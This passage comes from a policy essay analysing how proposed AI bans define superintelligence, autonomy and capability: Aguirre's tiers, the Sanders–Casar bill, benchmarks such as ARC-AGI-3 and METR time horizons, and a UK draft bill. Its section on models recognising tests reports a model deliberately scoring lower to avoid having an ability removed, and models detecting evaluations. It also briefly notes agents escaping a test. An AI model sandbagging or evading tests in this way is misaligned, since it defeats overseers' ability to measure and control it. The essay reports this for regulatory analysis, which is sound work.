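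Even on an agreed test, a model's score can depend on the software around it. AGI Society reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, with standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between requests. A law that relied on such a test would have to specify which setup counts.

### Properties that rise together

Aguirre's three properties are hard to separate in practice, though he treats them as distinct. A model that matches experts in law and medicine and is mediocre at everything else could count as intelligent but narrow, or as general but weak. The 2023 "Levels of AGI" framework, described in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), avoids some of this confusion by grading breadth and depth separately. Aguirre's definition mixes them, because a general model counts as intelligent only if it is good at many things.

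Autonomy depends on intelligence too, because mistakes accumulate over a long task. If an agent gets each step right 90% of the time and can't correct its errors, it will finish a 20-step task only about 12% of the time. At 97% per step, a figure Aguirre uses, it will finish about 54% of the time, and at 99.5% about 90% of the time. A developer who only meant to make a model more accurate would therefore also make it more autonomous.

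A model can also become autonomous after release, if another company puts it in a scaffold. Aguirre concedes that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. He suggests two technical remedies: training "myopic" models with little ability to plan, or building oracles that avoid answering questions about what to do.

Aguirre's legal definitions account for changes people could make to a system. Strong autonomy includes whatever people can easily make a system do, and the safe harbour for passive systems applies only if a system would remain passive "even under modest modification". Regulators should also assume that users will remove any removable safeguard from a widely available model, and that closed models will spread too unless their security is very good.

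That answers the objection that a company could sell a passive model and let its customers add the autonomy. But few highly capable general models would then qualify as passive, because adding a scaffold is usually easy. The oracle, one of the most useful kinds of Tool AI in the diagram, may be available only to developers who can keep their models secure or deliberately make them bad at planning. "Modest" is undefined. It presumably covers adding a web browser, but it is much less clear whether it covers a month of further training.

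One objection to Aguirre's test is that autonomy, generality and intelligence are all matters of degree. Aguirre can reply that he never meant them to define the absolute ban. He accepts that his categories are points on a continuous scale, and he expects regulators to deal with grey areas in the AI they manage. This is a fair defence of the licensing system, but it gives little help to a drafter who wants to prohibit general agents that stay below the computing caps.

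### The six systems under the tiers and caps

| System | Properties probably strong | Tier | Compared with the caps |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, the protein model | Intelligence | RT-1 | 0.2% of the training cap |
| B, the question-answerer | All three, if a scaffold is easy to add | RT-3 | 50% of the training cap |
| C, the tool-using agent | All three | RT-3 | 50% of the training cap, all from System B |
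| D, the retrained open model | Autonomy and generality, perhaps intelligence | RT-2 or RT-3 | 0.8% of the training cap |
| E, the agent team | At least the same as D | RT-2 or RT-3 | 8% of the running cap |
| F, the verified grid controller | Autonomy, perhaps intelligence | RT-1 or RT-2 | Planning model at 20% of the training cap |

None of the six systems exceeds a cap, so none faces an outright ban. System A faces much looser rules than under MIRI's treaty, since its developer could train it without asking for permission.

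Systems B and C are in the same tier, as they are under the compute laws, but for a better reason. System B needs approval because one easy step would make it an agent. Approval has to come at the System B stage because making System C involves no further training for officials to review.

System F's controller could qualify for the safe harbour for systems with a proof of safety. Its planning model is harder to classify, but it is at least general and intelligent, which puts it in RT-2, or in RT-3 if someone could easily make it autonomous. The rules on training would apply even in a sealed laboratory, where the rules on deployment might never apply.

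System D shows a mismatch between the tiers and the liability rules. Aguirre says the safe harbour for small systems should be set at no more than a tenth of the caps, which means at most 10^26 FLOP for training and 10^19 FLOP per second for running. If lawmakers chose those maximums, System D's size alone would exempt it from strict liability, even if it were strong in all three properties and needed official approval under RT-3.

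System E would escape it too. Its 8,000 chips, at 10^15 FLOP per second each, together run at 8×10^18 FLOP per second. That is eight times the reporting threshold, so the authorities would know about the system, but it is below the highest possible safe harbour and only 8% of the cap. At eight chips per agent, the owner could expand the team from 1,000 agents to 12,500 before reaching the cap.

A stricter reading of the training cap might eventually cover System E. Aguirre's chapter applies the 10^27 FLOP limit to all the computation behind any output, including earlier work by other AI systems. If the agents kept building on each other's results and no person significantly changed them, the total would pass 10^27 FLOP after just under four years at full speed.

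## The US bill that compares AI with human ability

Aguirre's absolute ban relies on computing caps. He uses autonomy, generality and intelligence only to decide which systems need a licence. A bill in the US Congress would instead imprison people for building AI that exceeds human ability.

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. The Senate bill is S. 5493. The press release from Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, cites a July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test.

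The bill is unlikely to pass the current Republican-controlled Congress, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), an Associated Press report. It will lapse if it hasn't passed when that Congress ends in January 2027. The sponsors were still promoting it in December, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), and Casar has suggested a narrower bill for the next Congress.

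### Two definitions in three weeks

The sponsors published a short summary on 3 September, before the full text was ready. The definition of superintelligence changed between the summary and the introduced bill. The table compares the summary in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Sanders and Casar) with the introduced text as described in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026).

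| Part of the definition | Summary of 3 September | Bill text of 23 September |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with humans | Abilities that "match or exceed" theirs | Performance that exceeds theirs |
| Breadth | "a broad range of domains or tasks" | Most domains or tasks |
| Catastrophe | Able to plan and carry out humanity's disempowerment, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government | Able to plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment |

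In both versions, a system is superintelligent if it meets either the human comparison or the catastrophe test. Ganglani (2026) points out in the blog post *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* that a narrow model able to design a deadly pathogen might therefore qualify without being generally intelligent.

The main objection to the first wording is that it also covered human-level AI. A system only as good as a competent accountant, translator and programmer would match people across a broad range of tasks. Most researchers would call that AGI. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) explains that superintelligence usually means something beyond AGI.

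OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on the day of the announcement. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president said the model might be powerful enough to count as AGI. If so, the first wording would have banned a product already on sale.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus opposed the bill within hours. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) supports an AI agency and thinks a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps for several years, but says a permanent, unilateral ban goes too far.

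There is a reasonable argument for banning human-level AI too. If a company could run a million copies of a system as good as its best researchers, those copies might build something far more capable before any regulator reacted. A government that wants to prevent superintelligence may therefore have to stop development earlier. But such a law would ban AGI, while the public would be voting for something called a ban on superintelligence.

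Changing "match or exceed" to "exceed" mostly answers the objection, but a system that did only slightly better than people at 51% of tasks would still meet the new test. By contrast, the Statement on Superintelligence requires AI to significantly outperform all humans at nearly everything.

The summary also covered a system that "can easily be modified" to reach the human standard. Aguirre uses similar wording to stop companies from selling a passive model and letting customers make it autonomous. Stan, Roll Call and the Associated Press describe the introduced text only in terms of what a system can already do. Without the wording about modification, a company could sell a model just short of the standard, and its customers could add the tools it needs to reach it.

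### Which people and which tasks

The final wording still doesn't settle whose performance AI has to exceed. Suppose officials test a system on 100 cognitive tasks, and it beats the average adult at 90 of them, the average professional in each field at 60, and the best person in the world at 20. It would exceed humans at most tasks by the first two standards but not by the third.

The phrase "domains or tasks" causes a second problem, because counting domains and counting tasks can give different results. Suppose the 100 tasks fall into ten domains, and software contains 40 of them. A system that outperforms humans at every software task and a third of the others exceeds them at 60 tasks, which is a majority. But software may be the only domain in which it is better overall. A prosecutor would say that a majority by either count is enough.

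Somebody also has to choose the 100 tasks. Including tasks such as comforting a child or judging whether a witness is lying will make the score depend on who marks the answers, but limiting the list to tasks a computer can mark will favour the work that AI does best.

### The precursor characteristics

The bill also prohibits systems that are not superintelligent but have a "superintelligence precursor characteristic". Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical article by Del Schlangen, quotes the definition as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six such characteristics, and nobody may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that has any of them, even inside a company.

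The table below lists five of the six, as described in Reason and Roll Call. The examples in the second column only illustrate how widely each could apply.

| Listed characteristic | Ordinary system that might have it |
|---|---|
| Able to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and development | A coding assistant |
| Able to hack into computers | A program that a bank uses to test its own security |
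| Able to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons | A model that predicts how proteins fold |
| Able to deceive humans | A poker program that bluffs |
| Able to modify its own functions | A spam filter that retrains itself every night |

The September announcement also included "subverting shutdown commands" among the dangerous abilities that the bill would ban.

A sensible court would probably acquit the owner of the poker program, because skill at poker will not lead to superintelligence. The other rows are harder to decide. Coding assistants speed up AI research, and companies building more powerful models are among their heaviest users.

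Schlangen argues that the bill would outlaw today's leading models. In their press release for the introduced bill, the sponsors said that current models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Schlangen also cites METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as models had between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development. It is debatable whether that is "greatly" accelerating research, but the bill also covers automating research, and "greatly" does not apply to that part.

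Ganglani concludes the opposite, that no current AI meets the bill's definition of superintelligence. Schlangen's post is about precursors, so both could be right. A model might be far from superintelligent and still be illegal because of what it might lead to. In practice, far more cases would probably depend on the list of precursors than on the definition of superintelligence.

Sanders has called for an immediate pause, and supporters who think today's leading models are already dangerous might be happy with a bill that covers them. But Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI, and he welcomed the "medical breakthroughs" AI could bring. A list that could also cover protein models puts some of those breakthroughs at risk.

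Banning precursors resembles the recommendation, in the lawyer's essay on defining an AGI ban, that lawmakers prohibit measurable steps toward a catastrophe. The bill names steps, but the characteristics reported don't specify in measurable terms how much faster research has to go or how much help with a weapon is too much.

In November Casar proposed a narrower "skinny bill" that might replace the existing one. It would be aimed against recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI, which then does the same. He thought some Republicans might support it. According to Schlangen, the existing bill mentions recursive self-improvement once without defining it, so the shorter bill would need its own definition.

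### The pause and the penalties

The third part of the bill does set a numerical threshold. Stan reports that the sponsors' section-by-section summary defines advanced AI as systems trained with 10^25 operations or more. Work on those systems would have to stop as soon as the bill became law. The EU's AI Act uses the same figure, but it requires European developers who reach it to manage risks and file documents, not to stop work.

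The pause would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. The bill sets no end date, so a president who left posts empty could prolong the pause for years. After the pause, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. According to Roll Call, they would also have to submit plans before development and get final approval before releasing a system to the public.

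People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which Ganglani describes as a court order dissolving the business. Sanders and Casar compare the prison term with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. But unlike somebody building a nuclear weapon, who knows what it is, an AI developer might not know whether a new model would beat humans in 49% of domains or 51%.

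### The void-for-vagueness doctrine

American courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague. This void-for-vagueness doctrine comes from the constitutional guarantee of due process. Courts reason that people need fair notice of what is illegal, and that police and prosecutors should not be free to make up the standard as they enforce the law.

The Supreme Court's 2015 decision in *Johnson v. United States* also concerned a law about what might happen. Samuel Johnson had pleaded guilty to having a gun as a convicted felon. Federal law required at least 15 years in prison for that crime if the defendant had three earlier convictions for violent felonies. The definition of a violent felony listed burglary, arson, extortion and crimes involving explosives, then added any crime that "otherwise involves conduct that presents a serious potential risk of physical injury to another". Prosecutors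 said the added wording covered Johnson's earlier conviction for possessing a short-barrelled shotgun.

The court struck down the added clause for two connected reasons. Judges had to imagine a typical version of each crime and estimate its risk, instead of looking at what the defendant had done, and the law did not specify how much risk was enough. The government replied that the clause obviously covered some crimes, but the court held that a law can be too vague even if a few cases are easy.

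The phrase "could lead to" superintelligence has both problems. A judge would have to imagine a series of future inventions and decide whether a present ability might contribute to it, without guidance on how likely the series must be. Almost any improvement in AI, including better chip cooling, could eventually lead to superintelligence.

The government's best answer would be that the offence is limited to the six listed characteristics, and that "could lead to" only introduces them. A jury could hear from experts and decide whether a real system can hack into computers. The *Johnson* court said it did not doubt the constitutionality of laws that apply a standard such as "substantial risk" to real conduct. On this reading, the hacking characteristic would probably survive a challenge, but the one that uses "greatly accelerate" would be less likely to.

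Exceeding humans in most domains also describes a real system rather than an imagined one. But two honest experts could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether the system is illegal, because one compares it with the average adult and the other with specialists, and more evidence would not resolve their disagreement. A court might settle the ambiguity by choosing the narrowest meaning, which compares the system with the best human in each domain, but the ban would then apply much later than its supporters want.

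Courts are more tolerant of vague wording when prosecutors must prove that defendants knew what they were doing. Schlangen notes that the bill's criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. In criminal law, recklessness usually means knowing about a serious risk and ignoring it. This requirement would protect a student who had no idea that a small model could deceive people, but not the leading laboratories, whose own safety reports discuss several of the listed abilities.

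The department could remove much of the uncertainty by issuing rules that specify the tests, the comparison group and the passing scores. Until then, developers working below 10^25 operations would not be covered by the pause and would have to judge for themselves whether a system had a forbidden characteristic.

### Renaming all AI "Super Intelligence"

In the week Sanders and Casar introduced their bill to ban superintelligence, President Trump started using "super intelligence" as a name for AI in general. Roll Call reports that he thought "artificial" made the technology sound fake. Tech Times UK's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence' Rebrand Creates A Bigger AI Problem* (2026) objected that the term already described hypothetical machines that surpass human abilities.

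On 29 September an executive order told federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The law firm Arnold & Porter has explained that the order did not change the legal definition of AI. As a result of the order, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that develops technical standards, now calls its general page on AI *Super intelligence* (2017). NIST updated the page the day after the order.

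The renaming should not affect a prosecution under the Sanders–Casar bill, because a court applies the definition in a statute, not the word's everyday meaning. Running a spam filter would not become a crime because the government calls it super intelligence. But the renaming makes public debate harder to follow. An agency could be funding "super intelligence" for weather forecasts while Congress debated a ban on "artificial superintelligence", and a voter could reasonably think they were the same thing. A treaty that used the word without defining it would be seriously ambiguous, since its largest signatory might mean any AI.

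### ARC-AGI-3 and the choice of software

If the wording is unclear, a regulator might use a test instead. One candidate is ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple puzzle games from the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation. The games have no instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. GPT-6 Astra's score on this test depended heavily on the software around the model.

When the foundation launched the test in March 2026, people could solve every game and the leading AI models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models.

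Under a ban that began at 90%, the same model would be legal with one set of software and illegal with the other. The higher score better shows what the model can do, so a regulator would presumably want to use it. But customers may find a better setup a month after the official test, without any change to the model, so under a law based on the best possible score, a developer could never be certain that its model would remain legal.

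Scores on ARC-AGI-3 also rose from almost nothing to 100% in eight months, less time than Congress usually takes to pass a law. If legislators had written the test into a statute at its launch, as a sign of dangerous AI that was still far off, the ban would already apply. A perfect score shows that a system can learn unfamiliar games, but not that it exceeds humans in most domains.

### METR's time horizons

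METR has a measure that is closer to what worries supporters of a ban, because it tracks how long a piece of work an agent can complete. METR's researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then give the same tasks to AI agents. Agents usually succeed at short tasks and fail at long ones, so the researchers fit a curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

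Here t is the time a skilled person needs for the task, h is the time horizon, and β describes how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the formula gives a 50% chance of success.

The horizon measures how long a task would take a person, not how long the agent works. An agent with a 12-hour horizon succeeds half the time on tasks that would take a person 12 hours, and it might finish one in 40 minutes.

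*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (METR, 2025) estimated a horizon of about 50 minutes for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the best model, and found that the best models' horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In February 2026, METR published an initial estimate of 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Later models are stronger, and by the end of 2026 the best agents often finished software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more.

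A legislature could in principle ban agents with a horizon above 40 hours, a working week. Such a ban would be much better than a limit on training compute at distinguishing System C, which works for a week at a time, from a chatbot. The law would still have to specify a success rate. If β is 1, an agent with a 50% horizon of 48 hours has an 80% horizon of 12 hours, so the ban would cover it only if the law used the 50% rate.

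The measurement is also least precise for the most capable systems, which a ban would target. The plausible range around METR's 14.5-hour estimate ran from 6 to 98 hours, because the agent had succeeded at most of the hardest tasks available. A prosecutor could not use that estimate to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the horizon was above 40 hours. Longer tasks would narrow the range, but someone would have to pay experts to spend weeks on each one. The result would still cover only software work, so a court would need other tests for law, medicine or persuasion.

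### Models that recognise a test

Developers normally want high scores, so existing benchmarks mostly measure systems performing as well as they can. Under a ban, a company could be shut down because of a high score, so developers would have a reason to want a lower one.

The model might also do badly on purpose. In *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024), researchers at Apollo Research gave models an arithmetic test. In one version, the models could read a document saying that the developers would remove a model's arithmetic ability if it scored above 50%. Although nobody had told it to fail, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 34% of the answers right when it had read the warning, compared with 99% when it had a reason to do well.

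That document made the consequences obvious, and a regulator could avoid leaving such clues. But models are also good at recognizing tests on their own. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) showed models 1,000 records of conversations and tasks, some from tests and some from real use, and asked how likely each was to be a test. They scored the answers on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, and a group of people scored 0.92. OpenAI's safety report for GPT-6.2 Astra says the model showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated than its predecessor did.

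Most of this evidence concerns models recognising tests, which does not mean they cheat on them. Regulators who can get a model's parameters also have a partial remedy. They can train a copy on a few good answers, which in experiments has often brought back abilities that researchers had deliberately hidden. They cannot do this if the developer gives them only a website for typing in questions, so a law that relies on tests would also have to require access to the parameters.

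### The AGI clause in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft

Microsoft and OpenAI have already tried to decide when AI reaches a human level, with billions of dollars at stake. After Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, its licence covered OpenAI's technology only up to AGI. OpenAI's charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and its board had the power to decide when the company had built it.

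This let one side end the other's rights by applying a definition almost as loose as the bill's. According to The Information, the companies later made an agreement, in 2023, that tied AGI to a system's ability to earn at least $100 billion in profit. Profit is easier to check than intelligence, but an advertising program could earn that much without being general, and a dangerous system might earn nothing.

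In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft ended the OpenAI board's sole power to declare AGI and required an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration. Revised terms announced in April 2026 largely removed the need to decide whether OpenAI had reached AGI. Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, and OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue until 2030 regardless of technical progress. In September, OpenAI's president said GPT-6 Astra might be powerful enough to count as AGI, but nothing in the revised terms depended on whether it was.

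The companies could replace the question with dates because they were only dividing up money. Legislators can't do that because they have to define what they are banning. They could still use an expert panel, as the companies had planned to, though the companies dropped the panel before it had to make a decision.

### The case for certified tests

The argument for capability tests is that they measure something much closer to the danger than the amount of computation is. A test can detect dangerous abilities in a small model distilled from a large one, or in an old model with a better scaffold, and it can clear a large model that turns out to be harmless.

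An expert regulator could also correct many of the faults in the bill's wording. Legislators handle drug safety by creating an agency that studies each drug and publishes a decision, rather than by defining safety and leaving juries to apply the definition. An AI department could similarly choose the human comparison group, replace tests when they stop being useful, test each system in several setups and keep some questions secret.

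The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), sponsored by Senator Josh Hawley, is a less sweeping proposal along these lines. It would create an Advanced AI Evaluation Program under the Secretary of Energy. MIRI is enthusiastic about the bill, though its own draft treaty relies on computing limits. *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, published by MIRI, praises the bill for directing tests at specific dangers, such as loss of control, weapons and scheming, and notes that developers would have to disclose their models' parameters, data and design before release. The tests would therefore measure particular abilities, and officials would not have to decide whether a system is better than humans at most things.

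To deal with vagueness, Congress could criminalize continuing only after the department has told a developer that its system is covered. Every developer would then have clear notice, and experts would make the difficult judgement before a prosecutor was involved.

Timing remains a problem, as it usually does, because a ban that relied on tests would cover keeping or releasing superintelligence but not building it. Sanders and Casar seem to accept that some developers may build it, because their summary has the department supervise "the destruction of artificial superintelligence". This plan is worrying because, by the bill's second definition, such a system could overpower humanity.

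Testing partly trained models would help. The summary calls for monitoring at every stage, and a department that tested a model after each tenth of its training could stop the work when the scores began to climb. These tests would probably miss an ability that appeared only when somebody added a scaffold at the end. Testing would also be harder under a treaty, because few governments would give a rival's inspectors the parameters of their best models.

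So tests seem much better suited to deciding which systems a company may release than to defining which systems it is a crime to develop. The bill's computing threshold is still its most usable rule for defining that crime.

### The six systems under the Sanders–Casar bill

| System | Exceeds humans in most domains | Covered by the pause | Has a listed characteristic |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, the protein model | No | No | Perhaps, if it helps to design biological weapons |
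| B, the question-answerer | Depends on the people and tasks chosen | Yes, at 50 times the threshold | Probably |
| C, the tool-using agent | Depends on the same choices, but more likely than B | Yes, because of System B's training | Very probably |
| D, the retrained open model | Probably not | No, at 82% of the threshold | Perhaps |
| E, the agent team | Unclear | No, if only D's training counts | More likely than D |
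| F, the verified grid controller | Controller no, planning model unclear | Planning model only, at 20 times the threshold | Planning model probably |

The human comparison correctly leaves System A outside the prohibition, since predicting protein structures is one task. The precursor list may still cover it, because a model that predicts the shape of a toxin could give some help to a person designing a weapon. The same prediction could also help someone else design an antidote.

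System B takes no actions, but it could still write code for AI researchers or explain how to attack a computer network. System C could carry out the attack. The bill therefore provides a better basis than a compute threshold for treating C as more dangerous, though both systems are likely to be illegal.

The second firm in System D is in the most difficult position because it is below the pause threshold and has no obvious signal to stop, but its reinforcement learning may teach the model to break into computers or carry out AI research. The firm could discover this only by testing the finished model, and possessing that model might already be a crime. The safest response would be to destroy the model at once, unless the department offered some protection to developers who reported what they had found.

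A court would have to decide whether System E's 1,000 agents count as one AI system. A single agent might not speed up AI research much, but a team of them running experiments day and night could.

System F's controller falls outside the bill, but the bill's ban on precursors covers the planning model that designed it. Keeping the model in a sealed laboratory does not exempt it, because the ban includes possession and internal use. The people who built the model could not use the proof that the controller is safe as a defence.

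## The UK bill that defines superintelligence by danger to the state

A British bill would ban superintelligence, which it defines as AI that could seriously damage national security by defeating or evading the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The definition does not mention the AI's level of intelligence, so the bill does not need to specify which people and tasks to compare AI with.

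The campaign group ControlAI wrote the bill with support from Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer, according to the group's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced it on 8 September 2026 under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher make a short case for a new law. Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back the bill. The government does not support it, and Ten Minute Rule bills rarely pass without government support.

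The campaign group ControlAI published its 42-section draft, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, the day before Sobel's speech, according to MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026). Parliament lists the bill without the word "Security", but the description of the ban that Stan quotes matches the draft's opening words. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* quotes the definition with "capability" where the published draft has "capabilities", so a slightly different version may exist. MPs often don't print such bills until shortly before the second reading, and Parliament scheduled this bill's second reading for 13 November.

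### A definition without intelligence

Section 3 of ControlAI's draft defines an artificial superintelligence system as an AI system that can cause serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the relevant human authorities in their work. Those authorities are the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. The wording leaves open whether a system must be able to defeat all four or just one, but a plural in a statute usually includes the singular, which suggests that one is enough.

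This has a clear advantage over the Sanders–Casar bill, because a court would not have to count the tasks at which AI beats the average adult. A very capable system that could not threaten the state would also fall outside the definition. The focus on security fits Sobel's reason for wanting a ban. In PoliticsHome's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*, he argues that superintelligence would be "a threat actor in its own right" rather than a weapon for a country to wield.

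Section 3 also covers some weapons, because it does not require the system to act by itself. Suppose a hostile government had an adaptive hacking program that could shut down every British police force's computers. The program could count as superintelligence even though it would do only one job and obey its operators. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, which Sobel proposed earlier as a change to a cybersecurity bill, would probably have excluded the program, because it covered AI that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability".

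More seriously, the definition depends on the state's strength as well as the AI's. If the police replaced their vulnerable software, the hacking program might stop being a superintelligence without anybody changing it. *Artificial intelligence update*, by the AI minister (Narayan 2026), mentions £210 million to improve the cyber security and resilience of public services, so the line between superintelligence and other AI should move. A developer has little chance of knowing where that line is, because governments keep the weaknesses of their armed forces and intelligence services secret.

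As with the definition in MIRI's draft treaty, nobody could safely test a finished system against this one, so officials would have to rely on simulations and expert opinion. They would also have to decide whether a system in a sealed laboratory "can" cause damage if it would first have to escape.

The bill would oblige the government to seek a worldwide ban. A system might be able to overwhelm a small country's police but not Britain's, so negotiators would have to agree which country's authorities to use as the standard.

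### Resources, skills and accelerants

Like the Chemical Weapons Convention, the draft puts more specific lists beneath a broad ban. The lists cover what it calls precursors to superintelligence.

| Precursor | Meaning | Named in the draft | Main legal consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resource | A measurable input that is essential to building superintelligence | Compute | Suppliers that the government designates must record who uses it |
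| Skill | An ability whose growth suggests that a system is getting closer to superintelligence | Hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money and developing dangerous technology | Developers must take precautions against materially improving it |
| Accelerant | A scientific or technical goal that would make superintelligence much easier to build | Automated AI research and development | Pursuing it is a crime |

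The Home Secretary would have to add each of these to the law through regulations, and could add others later.

The draft sets no limit on compute, so one customer could legally use 10^27 FLOP while another broke the law with a small fraction of that. A designated supplier, such as a large data centre company, would have to record each customer's identity, the amount of compute supplied and, if known, its purpose. Any supplier that suspected a customer of breaking the law would have to report the suspicion.

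Some of the precursor skills are common in ordinary business. One is the independent ability to control enough financial assets to buy infrastructure, services or staff, which an investment fund's trading program might already have. The fund's lawyers could argue that a skill is a precursor only if its growth reasonably indicates that superintelligence is near, and that better share trading does not. But the Home Secretary would be legally required to list the skill.

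### Independent action and material autonomy

All four skills count only if a system has them "independently". This is one of the few attempts to define autonomy in the words of a statute. Under section 5, a system has a skill independently if it can use it when human involvement is:

- nominal or perfunctory,
- limited to supplying resources or access, or to carrying out the system's directions, or
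- otherwise too slight to give a person meaningful control over the important steps.

If someone tells an agent to break into a bank and leaves every step to it, the agent is acting independently. An expert who chooses each method and uses AI only to write short pieces of code is in control. The summer's incidents, as Narayan describes them, fit the first case, because people set the task and the agent alone decided how to do it.

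The words about carrying out a system's directions could extend section 5 to a system that takes no actions itself, even if nobody gives it a scaffold. A chatbot without tools cannot attack a network itself, but it can tell a user which commands to type. If the user merely types them and reports what happened, the chatbot could count as having the hacking skill independently.

A different test, "material autonomy", applies to the accelerant of automated AI research. An AI system has material autonomy if it decides or materially influences the research's aims, designs or methods, and no person has specified or approved them before each important stage.

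Companies would find this test easier to apply, because approvals leave a record. It also looks easier to avoid, because section 5 discounts "nominal or perfunctory" involvement but section 6 has no such wording. A laboratory could let AI plan its next model and pay somebody to glance at a summary and click "approve" at the start of each stage. A judge might hold that real approval requires some understanding of the plan. The laboratory's lawyers would answer that the drafters knew how to exclude token involvement and did so only in section 5.

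The test matters because AI companies already use AI in their research. At a parliamentary committee on 30 November, Andy Burnham read out a letter in which the government's AI Security Institute said companies "are now using AI to build their next models" (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). Whether this would be a crime under the bill would depend on how much of the work AI does, who approves it and whether a substantial part happens in the United Kingdom.

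### Guilt before there is a superintelligence

In a 2025 LabourList article, *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation*, Sobel had called for a law "making the pursuit of superintelligence illegal". A ban on pursuit can apply while there is still time to stop a project. Section 7 of the draft bans pursuit in two ways.

The first offence is intentionally engaging in activities designed to develop superintelligence, or to "facilitate the development of" it. These include activities designed to produce a material improvement in a precursor skill. A prosecutor would therefore only have to prove that a company set out to build, for example, a much better hacking agent, not that it wanted superintelligence. Hoping to benefit people or having followed a voluntary safety code would not be a defence.

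That rule would cause trouble for legitimate security firms. A firm might train an agent to break into clients' networks, with their permission, to find flaws that the clients can then fix. The agent would be equally able to break in without permission, and the firm would have improved that ability on purpose. The prohibition also binds the Crown, so government cyber security teams would face the same problem.

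The second offence is recklessness. The prosecution must show a substantial risk that the work could develop superintelligence or facilitate its development. It must also show that the developer failed to consider the risk properly, or went ahead despite it, when a reasonable person with the same knowledge, expertise and resources would not have. This is broader than the usual meaning of recklessness, because a developer who never thought about the risk could also be guilty.

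Section 8 makes the first part much easier to prove. A court must presume a substantial risk if the work resulted in a material improvement in a precursor skill, or had a material connection with one. A prosecutor could then show jurors a rise in test scores instead of having to persuade them that a line of research might end in superintelligence. The draft does not expressly allow the developer to rebut this presumption, although it does allow rebuttal under a neighbouring rule, which treats a relevant breach of the official precautions as enough to establish recklessness unless there is evidence to the contrary.

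Individuals could go to prison for life for either offence. A company could face a fine of £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, and the court would have to order the forfeiture of relevant models, data and equipment. Employees who took part could also be guilty unless they showed that they did not intend to break the law, could not reasonably have known they were doing so and took all reasonable steps to avoid it.

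The draft gives some protection to people who accidentally find a forbidden ability. The Home Secretary would have to create a scheme within six months of the bill becoming law so that fear of prosecution does not deter them from reporting it. Developers would have to show that they had taken the required measures to avoid an offence.

### A coding improvement that also helps with hacking

A harder case is a company that trains a model to fix bugs and has no interest in hacking. After training, the model solves 65 of 100 programming problems, up from 50. It also breaks into 30 of 100 test networks without help, up from 15, because finding a bug is often the first step in exploiting it.

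The company probably has not committed the intentional offence, because it designed the training to improve programming. Recklessness is more likely. If doubling the success rate at hacking is a material improvement, the court must presume a substantial risk. The outcome then depends on whether the company considered that risk properly and whether a reasonable developer would have continued.

The drafters anticipated this kind of case in section 13, which requires the official precautions to cover abilities that are not precursor skills themselves but are likely to improve one. Developers would also have to filter their training data and avoid rewarding behaviour that contributes to a precursor skill. So a general coding improvement would not automatically be a crime, and a company that followed the rules would have a good argument that it had not been reckless. But following them would not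 be a complete defence, and the presumption of substantial risk would remain.

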